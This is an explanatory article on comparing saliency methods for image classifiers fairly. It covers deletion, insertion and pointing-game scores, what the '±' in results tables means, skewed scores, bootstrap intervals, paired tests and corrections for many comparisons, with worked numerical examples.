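# Comparing saliency methods fairly: sample size, the spread of AUC scores, random seeds and settings

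## What a comparison of saliency methods measures

An image classifier takes the pixels of a picture and returns a probability for each class, such as 0.90 for "goldfish" and 0.02 for "lobster". Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, and people cannot read the reason for the 0.90 from a network's millions of weights. A saliency map is an attempt to explain such an output. It is an array that scores each pixel's importance to one output, usually the probability of the top-ranked class, and people mostly view it as a heat map laid over the picture. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) starts with a picture of sheep in which ResNet50, a widely used network, also detects a cow. The saliency map for "cow" highlights the one black sheep.

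Saliency methods, the procedures that produce such maps, fall into a few families. Gradient methods take the derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel, so a pixel counts as important if a small change to it would change the score. Integrated Gradients sums these derivatives along a path from a blank image to the real one. Class activation map methods, such as Grad-CAM, take a weighted sum of the activations in one of the network's inner layers, often a grid of only 7 × 7 cells, and enlarge the result to image size. Perturbation methods hide parts of the image and record how the output changes. LIME hides patches of neighbouring pixels and fits a linear model to the outcomes, while RISE averages thousands of random masks, each weighted by the probability that the network returns for the masked image. These families overlap, since some class activation methods get their weights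 from gradients and others from perturbation.

Saliency methods often produce different maps for the same image and network. To compare the methods, researchers run each one on a sample of images, score every map, and pick the method with the best mean score.

### Why there is usually no correct map to score against

Saliency maps for ordinary photographs cannot be scored against a correct map, because nobody has one. People can outline a goldfish, but the network may have relied on the bowl. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (Samek, Binder and colleagues, 2015) states that "A heatmap is not a segmentation mask." *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tumour classifier whose positive training X-rays all have a small cross at the bottom. The network learns to rely on the cross, so a map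 that highlights it is right about the network, even though a radiologist would mark the map as wrong.

Part of the trouble is that "ground truth" has two meanings. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) separates the features that determine the label in the world from the features that a particular model uses. Saliency maps are claims about the features the model uses, and nobody knows what those are for a network trained on photographs.

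Synthetic images are the exception. Domeniconi and colleagues pasted circles, squares and triangles onto busy backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* books, with the same distribution of backgrounds for every class, so that the background could not help the network. After training networks to about 99% accuracy, they took the pixels of the shape as the true map. It is reasonable to assume that the evidence lies within the shape, but some of its pixels may not matter, because a network could separate squares from circles by the corners alone. FunnyBirds, a set of artificial birds, avoids this problem by removing one part at a time, such as a beak or a wing, and measuring how far the model's output falls.

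On real photographs, researchers use tests of the same kind, but without the clean removal. They change the pixels that the map ranks highly and check whether the output changes. There are many ways to do this. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues cite a review that counts more than 400 evaluation metrics for explanations in general, and the metrics need not agree. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) construct a toy model with four inputs and three explanations of a single output, and a different explanation scores best under each of three published criteria. Any ranking of saliency methods is therefore relative to the score used.

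### The deletion and insertion scores

The most common pair of scores comes from the RISE paper. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *Supplementary material for "RISE"*, write both out as short algorithms. Each takes a classifier $f$ that returns the probability of the class in question, an image $I$, a saliency map $S$, and a number $N$ of pixels to change per step. The deletion score works as follows:

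1. Run the classifier on the intact image and record the probability $h_0 = f(I)$.
2. Set the $N$ most important remaining pixels, in the order that $S$ gives, to zero, which makes them black.
3. Run the classifier on the damaged image and record the next probability.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no non-zero pixel remains. After $n$ steps there are $n+1$ probabilities, $h_0$ to $h_n$.
5. Plot each $h_i$ against $i/n$, the fraction of steps done, and take the area under the curve.

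If the map ranks the pixels that the classifier depends on highest, the probability drops sharply early on and the area is small, so a lower score is better. Insertion starts with a blurred copy of the image and restores $N$ original pixels per step, most important first, until the copy matches the original. The insertion score is again the area under $h_i$ plotted against $i/n$, but a higher score is better.

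The printed algorithm for the insertion score contains an error. The line that records $h_0$ uses $f(I)$, the output for the intact image, but must be meant to use the output for the blurred copy. With 224 steps, coding the algorithm as printed shifts the area by at most about 0.002, which is small but still larger than some of the gaps that papers report.

The algorithms leave the area itself to a function that they do not define. The trapezoid rule is the natural choice, and it gives

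$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{h_{i-1}+h_i}{2}.$$

A deletion run with four steps might give a probability of 0.9 for the intact image, then 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 after a quarter, half, three quarters and all of the pixels are removed. The four strips under the curve have areas of 0.175, 0.0875, 0.0375 and 0.0125, which add up to a deletion score of 0.3125.

Suppose a second method ranks the pixels of the same image differently, and the probabilities run 0.9, 0.7, 0.4, 0.1, 0. Its score is 0.4125, which is 0.1 worse. The first and last values are the same for both methods because removal always starts with the intact image and ends with a fully black one. Two methods can score differently on one image only if they remove its pixels in a different order, so the score ignores the size of the values in the map. If one map gives the goldfish's eye a thousand times the weight of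 its tail and another gives it one per cent more, they get the same score as long as they sort the pixels in the same order.

A deletion score does not generally equal the share of pixels that must be removed before the classifier stops recognizing the object. Hama, Mase and Owen (2022), in *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models*, interpret a score of 0.27 for a photograph of an albatross as meaning that about 27% of the pixels must be removed before the classifier no longer recognizes the bird at all. This would be exact if the curve stayed at 1 and then dropped straight to 0. The curve worked out above drops gradually. Its area is 0.31, but the probability has nearly halved when 25% of the pixels are removed and is still 0.2 at 50%.

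The black pixels, the blurred starting image and the step size are all choices, and other papers choose differently. Some also merge the insertion and deletion scores. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) subtracts the deletion area from the insertion area for each combination of method, image and model, giving a single score where higher is better.

### The area over the perturbation curve and the pointing game

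An older relative of the deletion score comes from Samek and colleagues. They divide the image into small regions, replace them one after another with random colours, most relevant first, and measure the area over the curve, that is, the average drop from the starting probability:

$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\left\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} \left( f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)}) \right) \right\rangle .$$

Here $x^{(0)}$ is the intact image, $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ replacements, $L$ is the number of replacements, and the angle brackets denote the average over all images. A higher score is better. For the first curve above, the drops are 0, 0.4, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and their average is 0.56. Samek and colleagues stopped after 100 regions of 9 × 9 pixels, or 15.7% of the image, because they reasoned that the order of the irrelevant pixels does not matter. A method that ranks the most relevant sixth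 of the image well and the rest badly can therefore do better on this score than on the deletion score.

Pixels can also be removed in the opposite order, least relevant first. A good map then keeps the probability high for longer, which leaves a small area over the curve. Readers can't tell which order was used from the name of the score. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) removes the least relevant pixels first, up to 90% of the image, and calls the area under that curve a deletion score. Higher is therefore better, the reverse of the RISE convention. The formula also expresses the removed fraction as a percentage, so the maximum score is 90 rather than 1. These scores should not be compared directly with deletion scores from other papers.

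Samek and colleagues also ran the test with the regions in random order, a baseline that should be used more often. On one of their three image sets, plain gradient maps scored below this baseline. That result is from 2015 and concerns a network applied to images unlike its training data, but the check takes little extra work and can still expose poor maps. In *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026), the maps for one network, DenseNet121, have a mean deletion score of 0.544, which is worse than the 0.508 for random pixel orders, since lower scores are better.

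The pointing game instead tests whether a map's highest point falls on the object. In *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016) take the map for a class that is present in the image and count a hit if its highest point lies inside the human-annotated object or within 15 pixels of it, and a miss otherwise. Each image therefore scores 1 or 0 for each class it shows. Accuracy is the share of hits within a category, and the paper reports the mean over categories, which can differ a good deal from the overall share of hits. For example, with 90 hits on 100 dogs and 1 hit on 2 kites, the mean over categories is 70%, while 89% of all the points are hits.

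In the pointing game, a rule that always points at the centre of the image, without using a classifier, scores 69.5% on the PASCAL VOC07 test photographs, because photographers tend to put the subject in the middle. The best method that Zhang and colleagues tried scored 85.1% there. On COCO, where the scenes are more crowded, the centre rule scores 27.7%. The pointing game also has the problem of the X-ray with the cross, because it scores maps against what people consider the object. It measures localization, and a method can localize well without being faithful to the network.

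### From image-level scores to a table of means

Whatever the score, the raw result of a comparison is a table with a row for each image and a column for each method. These are invented deletion scores for four images, the first of which is the one worked out above:

| Image | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Mean | 0.17 | 0.19 |

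A published table normally gives only each method's mean score. In the RISE paper, the mean deletion scores for ResNet50 on ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, are 0.1076 for RISE, 0.1217 for LIME, 0.1232 for Grad-CAM and 0.1421 for a sliding window that covers one square at a time. LIME is ahead of Grad-CAM by 0.0015, but judging whether that gap would survive a second run requires the per-image scores, which the table leaves out. Current benchmarks are larger but still average each method's scores over a set of images. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) runs 13 methods on 8 networks, wherever a method applies, and uses the same 1,000 images throughout.

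Four things can change a reported mean, and only one of them is a real difference between methods. The effect of which images were drawn is the easiest to see. In the small table, method A wins with a mean of 0.17 against 0.19 for method B, but without image 1 the means are 0.123 and 0.117 and method B wins. Using the same images for every method, as *Does Explainability Transfer?* does, prevents one method from getting an easier sample than another, but it doesn't show whether a different 1,000 images would have produced the same order.

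A random seed fixes the output of a random number generator, so it affects any step that involves chance, such as generating the masks for RISE, filling a region with noise or training the classifier. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing* reports mean deletion scores for three seeds, each over 200 test images. The scores are 0.544, 0.514 and 0.519 for DenseNet121, and 0.486, 0.512 and 0.485 for a ResNet18 variant. The seed controls the training of the models and perhaps also the draw of images. DenseNet121 scores higher with all three seeds, but the gap is 0.058 with the first and only 0.002 with the second. These scores compare networks rather than saliency methods on one network, but a single run would mislead a reader in the same way when comparing methods.

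Settings are the choices the experimenter makes in a method or a score. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) compared saliency methods on breast MRI scans. Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout, a method for transformer networks, had the two best deletion results throughout, but their order depended on what replaced the removed pixels.

Using more images averages out the luck of the sample, and repeating runs averages out the luck of the seeds, but neither removes the effect of a setting. With ten thousand images and black replacement pixels, we can compare methods very precisely for that setting, but the method that wins may still lose with blurred replacement pixels.

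## What the mean, the standard deviation and the "±" in a table say

Many papers print a second number beside each mean, in brackets or after a "±". Sometimes it measures how much the scores differ from image to image, and sometimes how far off the mean is likely to be. With 100 images the first is ten times the second, so a reader who mixes them up will badly misjudge either the spread of the scores or the precision of the mean.

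### Standard deviation, standard error and confidence interval

Let $x_1, \dots, x_n$ be the image-level scores of one method, that is, one column of the four-image table above. Their mean $\bar{x}$ and standard deviation (SD) $s$ are

$$\bar{x} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i, \qquad s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\bar{x})^2}.$$

Method A scored 0.31, 0.08, 0.22 and 0.07, with a mean of 0.17. The deviations from the mean are 0.14, −0.09, 0.05 and −0.10, and their squares add up to 0.0402. Dividing by $n-1 = 3$ and taking the square root gives an SD of 0.116. Some software, including NumPy by default, divides by $n$ instead, which would give 0.100 here. With 100 images, the two versions differ by only half a per cent.

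The SD describes the images, as scored by one method on one classifier. Running more images gives a better estimate of it but does not make it smaller, just as measuring more people does not make them more alike in height. More images do improve the mean, and the standard error (SE) measures by how much:

$$\text{SE} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

The standard error (SE) estimates how much the mean would vary if someone repeated the run many times with a fresh random sample of $n$ images each time. It equals $\mathrm{SD}/\sqrt{n}$ because the variances (squared SDs) of independent scores add, so the sum of $n$ scores has $n$ times the variance of one score. Dividing the sum by $n$ to get the mean divides its variance by $n^2$, which leaves $1/n$ of the variance of one score. Halving the SE therefore takes four times as many images.

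A 95% confidence interval for the mean runs from $\bar{x} - t \cdot \text{SE}$ to $\bar{x} + t \cdot \text{SE}$. The multiplier $t$ is 3.18 for four images and 1.98 for 100, and it approaches 1.96 for large samples. If many researchers each drew their own sample and computed such an interval, about 95% of the intervals would contain the mean over the whole collection of images. Method A's SE is 0.058, so its interval is 0.17 ± 0.18, or −0.01 to 0.35. The negative part of that range is impossible because a deletion score cannot be below zero. Method B's mean of 0.19 lies near the middle of the interval, so the four images provide almost no evidence about which method is better.

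### Four possible meanings of "±"

In their 2023 survey of explanation methods, Bodria et al. report a mean insertion score of 0.50 for RISE on 100 ImageNet images, with an SD of 0.26. Another author could print the same result in several ways:

| Number after the "±" | Printed result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| SD over images | 0.50 ± 0.26 | How much image-level scores differ |
| Half of a 95% confidence interval | 0.50 ± 0.052 | Uncertainty of the mean |
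| SE | 0.50 ± 0.026 | Uncertainty of the mean |
| SD over repeated runs | perhaps 0.50 ± 0.001 | How much the mean changes with new random masks |

The size of the "±" in the last row comes from the RISE paper, where the symbol has this same meaning. The paper's results table gives RISE a deletion score of 0.1076 ± 0.0005 for ResNet50, and Petsiuk and colleagues state that the "±" values are SDs over three independent runs. They do not state whether the three runs used the same images.

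This would be hard to guess from the numbers. The scores come from ImageNet's validation split, which has 50,000 images. If the 0.0005 were an SE over all of them, the SD over images would be 0.0005 × √50,000, or about 0.11, which is an ordinary value. The same calculation rules out that reading for the deletion score on VGG16, an older network. The "±" there is 0.0025, which would imply an SD of 0.56, and scores between 0 and 1 cannot have an SD above 0.5. This kind of check sometimes rules out a reading, but an author can make it unnecessary by stating what the "±" means in half a sentence under the table.

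### Reading a table with standard deviations

Bodria et al. compared saliency methods on three data sets: MNIST (small grey images of handwritten digits), CIFAR (colour photographs of 32 × 32 pixels) and ImageNet. They picked 100 images at random from each and printed every method's mean score with a second number in brackets. Their note under the table identifies the bracketed number as the SD over the 100 instances. Since √100 is 10, each SE is a tenth of the number in brackets. For six of the nine methods, the results on two of the scores are:

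| Method | ImageNet insertion: mean (SD) | SE | CIFAR deletion: mean (SD) | SE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.50 (0.26) | 0.026 | 0.124 (0.07) | 0.007 |
| XRAI | 0.40 (0.26) | 0.026 | 0.144 (0.07) | 0.007 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.37 (0.23) | 0.023 | 0.118 (0.07) | 0.007 |
| LIME | 0.34 (0.25) | 0.025 | 0.221 (0.19) | 0.019 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.28 (0.19) | 0.019 | 0.127 (0.11) | 0.011 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.21 (0.19) | 0.019 | 0.153 (0.12) | 0.012 |

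XRAI pools Integrated Gradients values over segments of the image. DeepLIFT traces how the output changes when the real image replaces a reference image.

To judge a gap between two means, we need the SE of the gap:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{gap}} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2 + \text{SE}_B^2}.$$

This formula treats the two methods as if they ran on separate images. When both ran on the same images, the paired differences usually give a more precise comparison, but readers can't calculate them from a table of means and SDs.

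On ImageNet insertion, RISE leads LIME by 0.16. The SE of that gap is $\sqrt{0.026^2 + 0.025^2} = 0.036$, so the gap is more than four times its SE, and its 95% interval runs from about 0.09 to 0.23. Sampling chance does not plausibly explain a lead this large.

The methods at the top of the CIFAR deletion column are much closer together. RISE is ahead of DeepLIFT by 0.003, with an SE of 0.013, which gives an interval from −0.023 to 0.029. Either method could be better by 0.02 over the whole of CIFAR, and these 100 images can't show which. Integrated Gradients has the lowest mean, but it leads RISE by only 0.006, with an SE of 0.010. Bodria et al. highlight the best explainers in bold, as most authors do, which makes a lead of 0.006 look as reliable as one of 0.16.

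The size of a gap alone doesn't show whether it is due to chance. On MNIST deletion, RISE scores 0.120 and Integrated Gradients 0.128, both with an SD of 0.01. The gap of 0.008 is hardly larger than the one on CIFAR, but its SE is only 0.0014, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. It may still be too small to matter in practice.

These intervals account only for the choice of images. For RISE on ImageNet insertion, the interval is 0.45 to 0.55. Petsiuk and colleagues report 0.6663 for the same method on the same data set, also with VGG16. That is 0.17 above the middle of the interval, or more than six SEs, so the difference probably comes from the settings or the software.

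### Why overlapping standard deviations do not mean a tie

The range from one SD below the mean to one SD above it shows where the scores of individual images tend to fall. On ImageNet insertion, this range is 0.24 to 0.76 for RISE and 0.09 to 0.59 for LIME. If the scores followed a bell curve, a random image scored with LIME would beat a different random image scored with RISE about a third of the time. The data can still show clearly that RISE has the better mean, even though many readers would call the overlapping ranges a draw.

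With 10,000 images and the same means and SDs, the gap of 0.16 would be 44 times its SE, but the two SD ranges would overlap exactly as much as they do now. Checking whether the SD ranges overlap therefore can't test whether the means differ, because the result doesn't depend on the amount of data.

Overlapping confidence intervals are a better sign of doubt, but they can also mislead. RISE's interval is 0.448 to 0.552 and XRAI's is 0.348 to 0.452, so at the printed precision they just overlap. But the interval for the gap between the two methods is 0.10 ± 0.07, which excludes zero. The two half-widths, about 0.052 each, add up to 0.103, while the half-width for the gap is only 0.073, because independent errors partly cancel and combine as the root of the sum of squares. Computing the interval for the gap is safer than comparing two intervals by eye.

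Naretto, Bodria and colleagues published much the same image table, with two more methods, in *Benchmark analysis of black-box local explanation methods* (2022). They cite the high SDs of the insertion and deletion scores as a sign that the methods are "very noisy and unstable", but the SDs cannot show this. Integrated Gradients with a fixed black starting image has no randomness, so running it twice on one photograph produces the same map and the same score, yet its SD on ImageNet insertion is 0.23. The scores vary because the photographs differ. The classifier may start at a probability of 0.99 for one and 0.40 for another, and some objects remain visible under heavy blurring while others do not. Naretto and colleagues also measured how much each map changes when the input changes slightly, which is proper evidence about stability.

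They also ran a Nemenyi test, which compares the average ranks of the methods, and found none significantly better than the rest. This is compatible with RISE's clear lead over LIME on ImageNet insertion because, judging by their description, the test ranks the methods within each data set and metric, not within each image. If each combination of their three data sets and three metrics gave one ranking, there were nine rankings of 11 methods, and two methods had to differ by about 5 places in average rank, out of a possible 10, for the difference to be significant. With one ranking from each of 100 images, about 1.5 places would have been enough. A test with so few rankings misses most real differences, so its result is weak evidence that the methods are equal.

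### When only one method has a spread

Some tables give a spread for only one method, nearly always the one the paper proposes. *A generalizable saliency map-based interpretation of model outcome* (Thakur and Fischmeister, 2020) proposes a method related to RISE that needs fewer masked images. For deletion with VGG16 on ImageNet, its table gives 12.23/0.1 (mean in per cent/SD) for the new method and 12.66, with no SD, for RISE. Lower is better, so the new method leads by 0.43 percentage points.

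There is no way to tell whether this lead is real. The SE of a gap needs a spread for both methods, and it also needs the number of images, which Thakur and Fischmeister do not give. Nor do they explain whether the SD is over images or over runs, or whether it is in per cent like the mean. Different readings lead to different verdicts:

- Suppose the 0.1 is an SD over runs, in percentage points. The lead is then more than four times the new method's SD, which looks convincing. But RISE varies between runs too, and Petsiuk and colleagues measured an SD of 0.25 points for this network, data set and score. Combining the two gives 0.27, and the lead is only 1.6 times that.
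- Suppose instead that the 0.1 is an SD over images on a scale from 0 to 1, which makes it 10 points. If RISE has a similar SD and there were 100 images, the SE of the gap is 1.4 points, and a lead of 0.43 means nothing.

Both readings are hard to reconcile with other cells of the table, where the SD is as low as 0.001. It also helps to read the means before considering the spreads. Thakur and Fischmeister conclude that their method outperforms the others on both data sets and all three networks, but with VGG16 on ImageNet, RISE has a better insertion score (59.47 against 58.72), and guided backpropagation, a gradient method, has a far better deletion score (3.13 against 12.23).

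The RISE paper also gives a "±" only for its own method, although LIME draws random samples too. This hardly matters for ResNet50, where RISE leads LIME on deletion by 0.0141, or 28 times RISE's SD over runs. For VGG16, the lead is only 0.0034 and the SD is 0.0025. Three new runs of RISE could plausibly close much of that gap, and it is unknown how much three runs of LIME would change it.

A spread reported for only one method can still count against a claim. If a paper's SE for its own method is as large as its lead, and the comparison is unpaired, the missing SE can only add to the uncertainty in the difference. A small SE for one method doesn't support the claim, because the other method's SE may be large. When scores lie between 0 and 1, though, the mean limits how large the missing SE can be. Such a score is never smaller than its own square, so the mean of the squares is at most the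 mean $m$. The variance is the mean of the squares minus $m^2$, so it is at most $m(1-m)$. For RISE's 12.66%, that puts the SD at no more than 0.33. With 10,000 images, its SE would be at most 0.33 points, and that limit is still too large to confirm a lead of 0.43 points.

### Skewed scores and dominant images

Deletion scores cannot fall below 0 and insertion scores cannot rise above 1. Good maps push scores towards these limits, so the distribution is often lopsided. For Integrated Gradients on ImageNet deletion, Bodria et al. report a mean of 0.019 and an SD of 0.04. One SD below the mean would be −0.021, which is impossible, so most images must score close to zero, with a few far above.

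We can use the mean of 0.019 and the standard deviation of 0.04 to estimate how high the highest score, $M$, must be. Each squared score is at most $M$ times the score itself, so the mean of the squares is at most $M$ times the mean. The mean of the squares is about $0.019^2 + 0.04^2 = 0.00196$, and dividing by 0.019 gives about 0.10. At least one image therefore scored about 0.10 or more, five times the mean.

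The mean and SD leave the rest of the picture open. Here are two invented sets of 100 scores that would both appear in the table as 0.019 (0.04):

| Scores | Mean | SD | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 images at 0.015, one at 0.415 | 0.019 | 0.04 | 0.015 |
| 95 images at 0.010, five at 0.190 | 0.019 | 0.04 | 0.010 |

In the first set, a single image raises the mean from 0.015 to 0.019. DeepLIFT has a mean of 0.014 in the same column of the real table, so one photograph could account for four fifths of the gap between the two methods. It is better to inspect such an image than to drop it, because the cause may be a bug, a map that failed badly, or a quirk of the score. For instance, if the network gives the class a high probability even for an all-black picture, every method will get a poor deletion score on that image.

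The median is the middle score when all scores are sorted, and the quartiles separate the lowest and highest quarters from the rest. They belong in the table next to the mean whenever the SD is more than about half the distance from the mean to the nearest limit. Every ImageNet deletion score that Bodria et al. report meets this condition. RISE's insertion score on MNIST, 0.978 with an SD of 0.03, also meets it, and the scores there cluster near the upper limit.

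Medians shouldn't replace means, though. In the second invented set, the median and both quartiles are 0.010, so none of them reflects the five failures. Someone who needs a method that seldom fails would do better to report the share of images above a fixed score.

Sometimes no summary number is adequate. On MNIST deletion, LIME has a mean of 0.388 and an SD of 0.21, while RISE has an SD of 0.01. Digits that are easy or hard for every method can't explain a spread twenty times as large, so the SD here points to LIME itself. Bodria et al. note that LIME sometimes treats an entire small image as one patch, so its map has the same value everywhere and gives no order in which to remove the pixels. The mean of 0.388 may well combine scores from decent maps and useless ones, and a histogram of the 100 scores would show whether it does.

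### A bootstrap interval for one mean

Skewed scores also cause trouble for the usual confidence interval. In the first invented set the SE is 0.004, and the formula gives 0.011 to 0.027. The lower end is below every score in the sample, which makes no sense. The bootstrap, which the statistician Bradley Efron introduced in 1979, avoids this by using the scores themselves in place of a symmetric formula:

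1. Take the $n$ image-level scores of one method.
2. Draw $n$ scores from them at random with replacement, so that some images appear twice or more and others not at all.
3. Compute the mean of the drawn scores.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 10,000 times, which takes seconds because the classifier doesn't run again.
5. Sort the 10,000 means. The 250th and the 9,750th are the ends of a 95% interval.

We can work out the result for the first invented set without a computer. Each resampled mean is 0.015 plus 0.004 for every copy of the extreme image. About 37% of the resamples contain no copy, so the lower end of the interval is 0.015. About 8% contain at least three copies, but fewer than 2% contain more than three, so the upper end is 0.015 + 3 × 0.004 = 0.027. The interval now reaches further above the mean of 0.019 than below it, as it should with scores like these. The bootstrap and the formula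 would give nearly the same interval for a more even distribution, which RISE's insertion scores on ImageNet probably have. The same steps work for the median if it replaces the mean in step 3.

The bootstrap cannot make up for images that the sample lacks. Suppose one in every 100 images in the full collection behaves like the extreme one. 37% of all samples of 100 images then contain no such image. Every score in those samples is 0.015, so the bootstrap returns an interval of zero width around a mean that is too low. Even a million resamples would not change this, and only more images would help. The bootstrap fails on very small samples for the same reason. Four images allow only 35 different resamples, all made up of the same four scores.

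## Comparing methods on the same images

Nearly every comparison runs all its methods on the same images, which helps a good deal. A photograph that the classifier recognizes with near certainty tends to give every method a high deletion score. Subtracting one method's score from another's on each image removes this shared part.

In the four-image table above, the paired differences (method A's score minus method B's) are −0.10, −0.02, 0.05 and −0.01. Their mean is −0.02, and this mean always equals the difference between the two methods' mean scores. The paired differences have an SD of only 0.062, while the two columns of scores have SDs of 0.116 and 0.152. The SE of the mean difference is 0.062/√4, or 0.031. The formula for separate images gives 0.095, about three times as much. Four images are still too few to tell which method scores higher, because the 95% interval runs from −0.12 to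 0.08 and so includes zero.

### The variance of a paired difference

Let $a_i$ and $b_i$ be the two methods' scores on image $i$, and $d_i = a_i - b_i$ the paired difference. Its deviation from the mean difference is

$$d_i - \bar{d} = (a_i - \bar{a}) - (b_i - \bar{b}).$$

Squaring the right-hand side gives the two squared deviations minus twice their product. Adding up over all images and dividing by $n-1$ then gives

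$$s_d^2 = s_A^2 + s_B^2 - 2\,r\,s_A s_B, \qquad \text{SE}_{\text{gap}} = \frac{s_d}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

Here $r$ is the correlation between the two methods' scores across the images. It is 1 if the scores rise and fall in perfect proportion, and 0 if one method's score doesn't help predict the other's. When $r = 0$, the formula reduces to the one for separate images.

Suppose a paper prints insertion scores for 100 images with SDs of 0.21 and 0.20, and method A leads by 0.04. The verdict depends on a number that the paper doesn't print:

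| Correlation | SD of the differences | SE of the gap | Gap divided by SE | 95% interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.290 | 0.0290 | 1.4 | −0.018 to 0.098 |
| 0.5 | 0.205 | 0.0205 | 1.9 | −0.001 to 0.081 |
| 0.8 | 0.130 | 0.0130 | 3.1 | 0.014 to 0.066 |

If the correlation is 0, the lead could easily be chance; at 0.5 it is borderline, and at 0.8 it is fairly secure. Across all correlations from −1 to 1, the same two SDs are compatible with a lead of 1 to 40 SEs. A table of separate SDs, even carefully labelled ones, is therefore not enough to settle a close comparison.

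Published correlations vary widely. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2020) measured rank correlations between the scores of different methods on 10,000 small photographs. For the area over the perturbation curve with the most relevant pixels removed first, the mean correlation over pairs of methods was between 0.47 and 0.67, depending on the settings. Rank correlations are only a rough guide to $r$, but if $r$ were in that range, pairing would help about as much as using two to three times as many images.

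Pairing helps less with other scores. Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, combined four photographs into a mosaic and measured how much of a map's weight fell on the photographs of the right class. On mosaics of cats and sports cars, most correlations between methods were close to zero, the highest was 0.54, and a few were negative. On mosaics of two similar dog breeds, however, the correlation between Grad-CAM and its variant Grad-CAM++ was nearly 1. When the correlation is negative, the paired SE is larger than the unpaired one, but it is still the right one to use.

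### From paired differences to a result

Anyone who has the image-level scores doesn't need to know the correlation, because the SD of the differences already contains it. The procedure is short:

1. Run both methods on every image, with the same network, the same target class and the same settings of the score, and save one row per image.
2. Subtract B's score from A's in each row. State which sign favours A, since a negative difference is good for deletion and bad for insertion.
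3. Plot the differences as a histogram.
4. Report their mean with a 95% interval, from the SE or from a bootstrap.
5. Report the share of images on which A wins, and count ties separately.

If a method crashes on an image or returns a map with the same value everywhere, dropping that image for that method alone breaks the pairing. It is better to drop the image for both methods and report how many were dropped, or to give the failed map the score of a random pixel order. Using the random score is fairer when failures are part of how the method behaves.

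The histogram can show patterns that can't be seen in the mean, such as a long tail of bad losses, or two humps because A is better on one kind of photograph and worse on another. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2024) include such a plot for object detection models in *Interpreting Object-level Foundation Models via Visual Precision Search*. They compute how much their method improves on a baseline for each sample, and plot the distribution for three data sets. This is good practice, but few papers do it. In the text, they add only that the method wins on "the majority of samples", which could mean 55% or 95%. They could easily have given the exact share.

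### Four paired tests and the questions behind them

Many authors also want a p-value, the probability of a result at least this far from zero if there were no difference. Not all paired tests assess the same kind of difference. For example, suppose method A's insertion score is better than method B's by 0.01 on 80 of 100 images and worse by 0.08 on the other 20. The mean difference is 0.8 × 0.01 − 0.2 × 0.08 = −0.008, so B is better on average even though A is better on most images.

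| Test | What it assumes, besides independent images | Question | Result in the invented case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired t-test | The mean difference would follow a bell curve over repeated samples | Is the mean difference zero? | B better, p = 0.03 |
| Paired bootstrap | The sample contains rare cases in roughly the right proportion | How large is the mean difference? | B better by 0.001 to 0.015 |
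| Wilcoxon signed-rank test | Differences spread symmetrically around their centre | Is that centre zero? | A better, p = 0.009 |
| Sign test | Nothing more | Does A win on half of the images? | A better, p about one in a billion |

The t-test divides the mean difference by its SE, here −0.008/0.0036 = −2.2. The individual differences don't have to be normally distributed, because with a hundred or more images the distribution of their mean is usually close to normal, unless a few images dominate.

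The Wilcoxon test, which Frank Wilcoxon published in 1945, ranks the differences by size, ignoring the sign and giving the smallest rank 1. It then compares the sum of the ranks of A's wins with the sum of the ranks of its losses. In the invented case, the 80 small wins have an average rank of 40.5 and the 20 large losses an average rank of 90.5, so the totals are 3,240 and 1,810, in A's favour. A loss eight times as large as a win counts for only a little more than twice as much. If the differences are symmetric, their mean and median are equal and the test provides evidence about both. Without symmetry, a significant result can favour one method while the mean favours the other, as happens here. Researchers often choose the Wilcoxon test because their scores are skewed, but when the differences are skewed, the test no longer supports a claim about means.

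The paired bootstrap follows the steps given earlier for one mean, except that it resamples images and keeps all methods' scores for each image together. Resampling each method's scores separately would lose the pairing and give the wide interval that applies when methods are tested on different images.

The t-test and the paired bootstrap are suitable for comparing mean scores, and the sign test is suitable for comparing the share of images on which each method wins. Researchers have to choose the test before the run, because anyone who tries several tests and reports the lowest p-value will find a winner too often. A confidence interval is more useful than a p-value in any case, because almost any gap becomes statistically significant with enough images, and only the interval shows whether the gap is larger than the smallest difference that would matter to the reader.

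### Correcting for many pairs

With $k$ methods there are $k(k-1)/2$ pairs. *Does Explainability Transfer?* uses 13 methods, which gives 78 pairs. If all 13 were equally good, testing each pair at the 5% level would still produce about four "significant" differences on average.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, m. Sture Holm's 1979 method gives the same protection and misses fewer real differences. It sorts the p-values from small to large, compares the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. If a new method is compared with four rivals and the p-values are 0.004, 0.015, 0.020 and 0.300, the thresholds are 0.0125, 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05, so the new method beats three rivals. Under Bonferroni, the threshold would be 0.0125 for all four comparisons, and the new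 method would beat only one.

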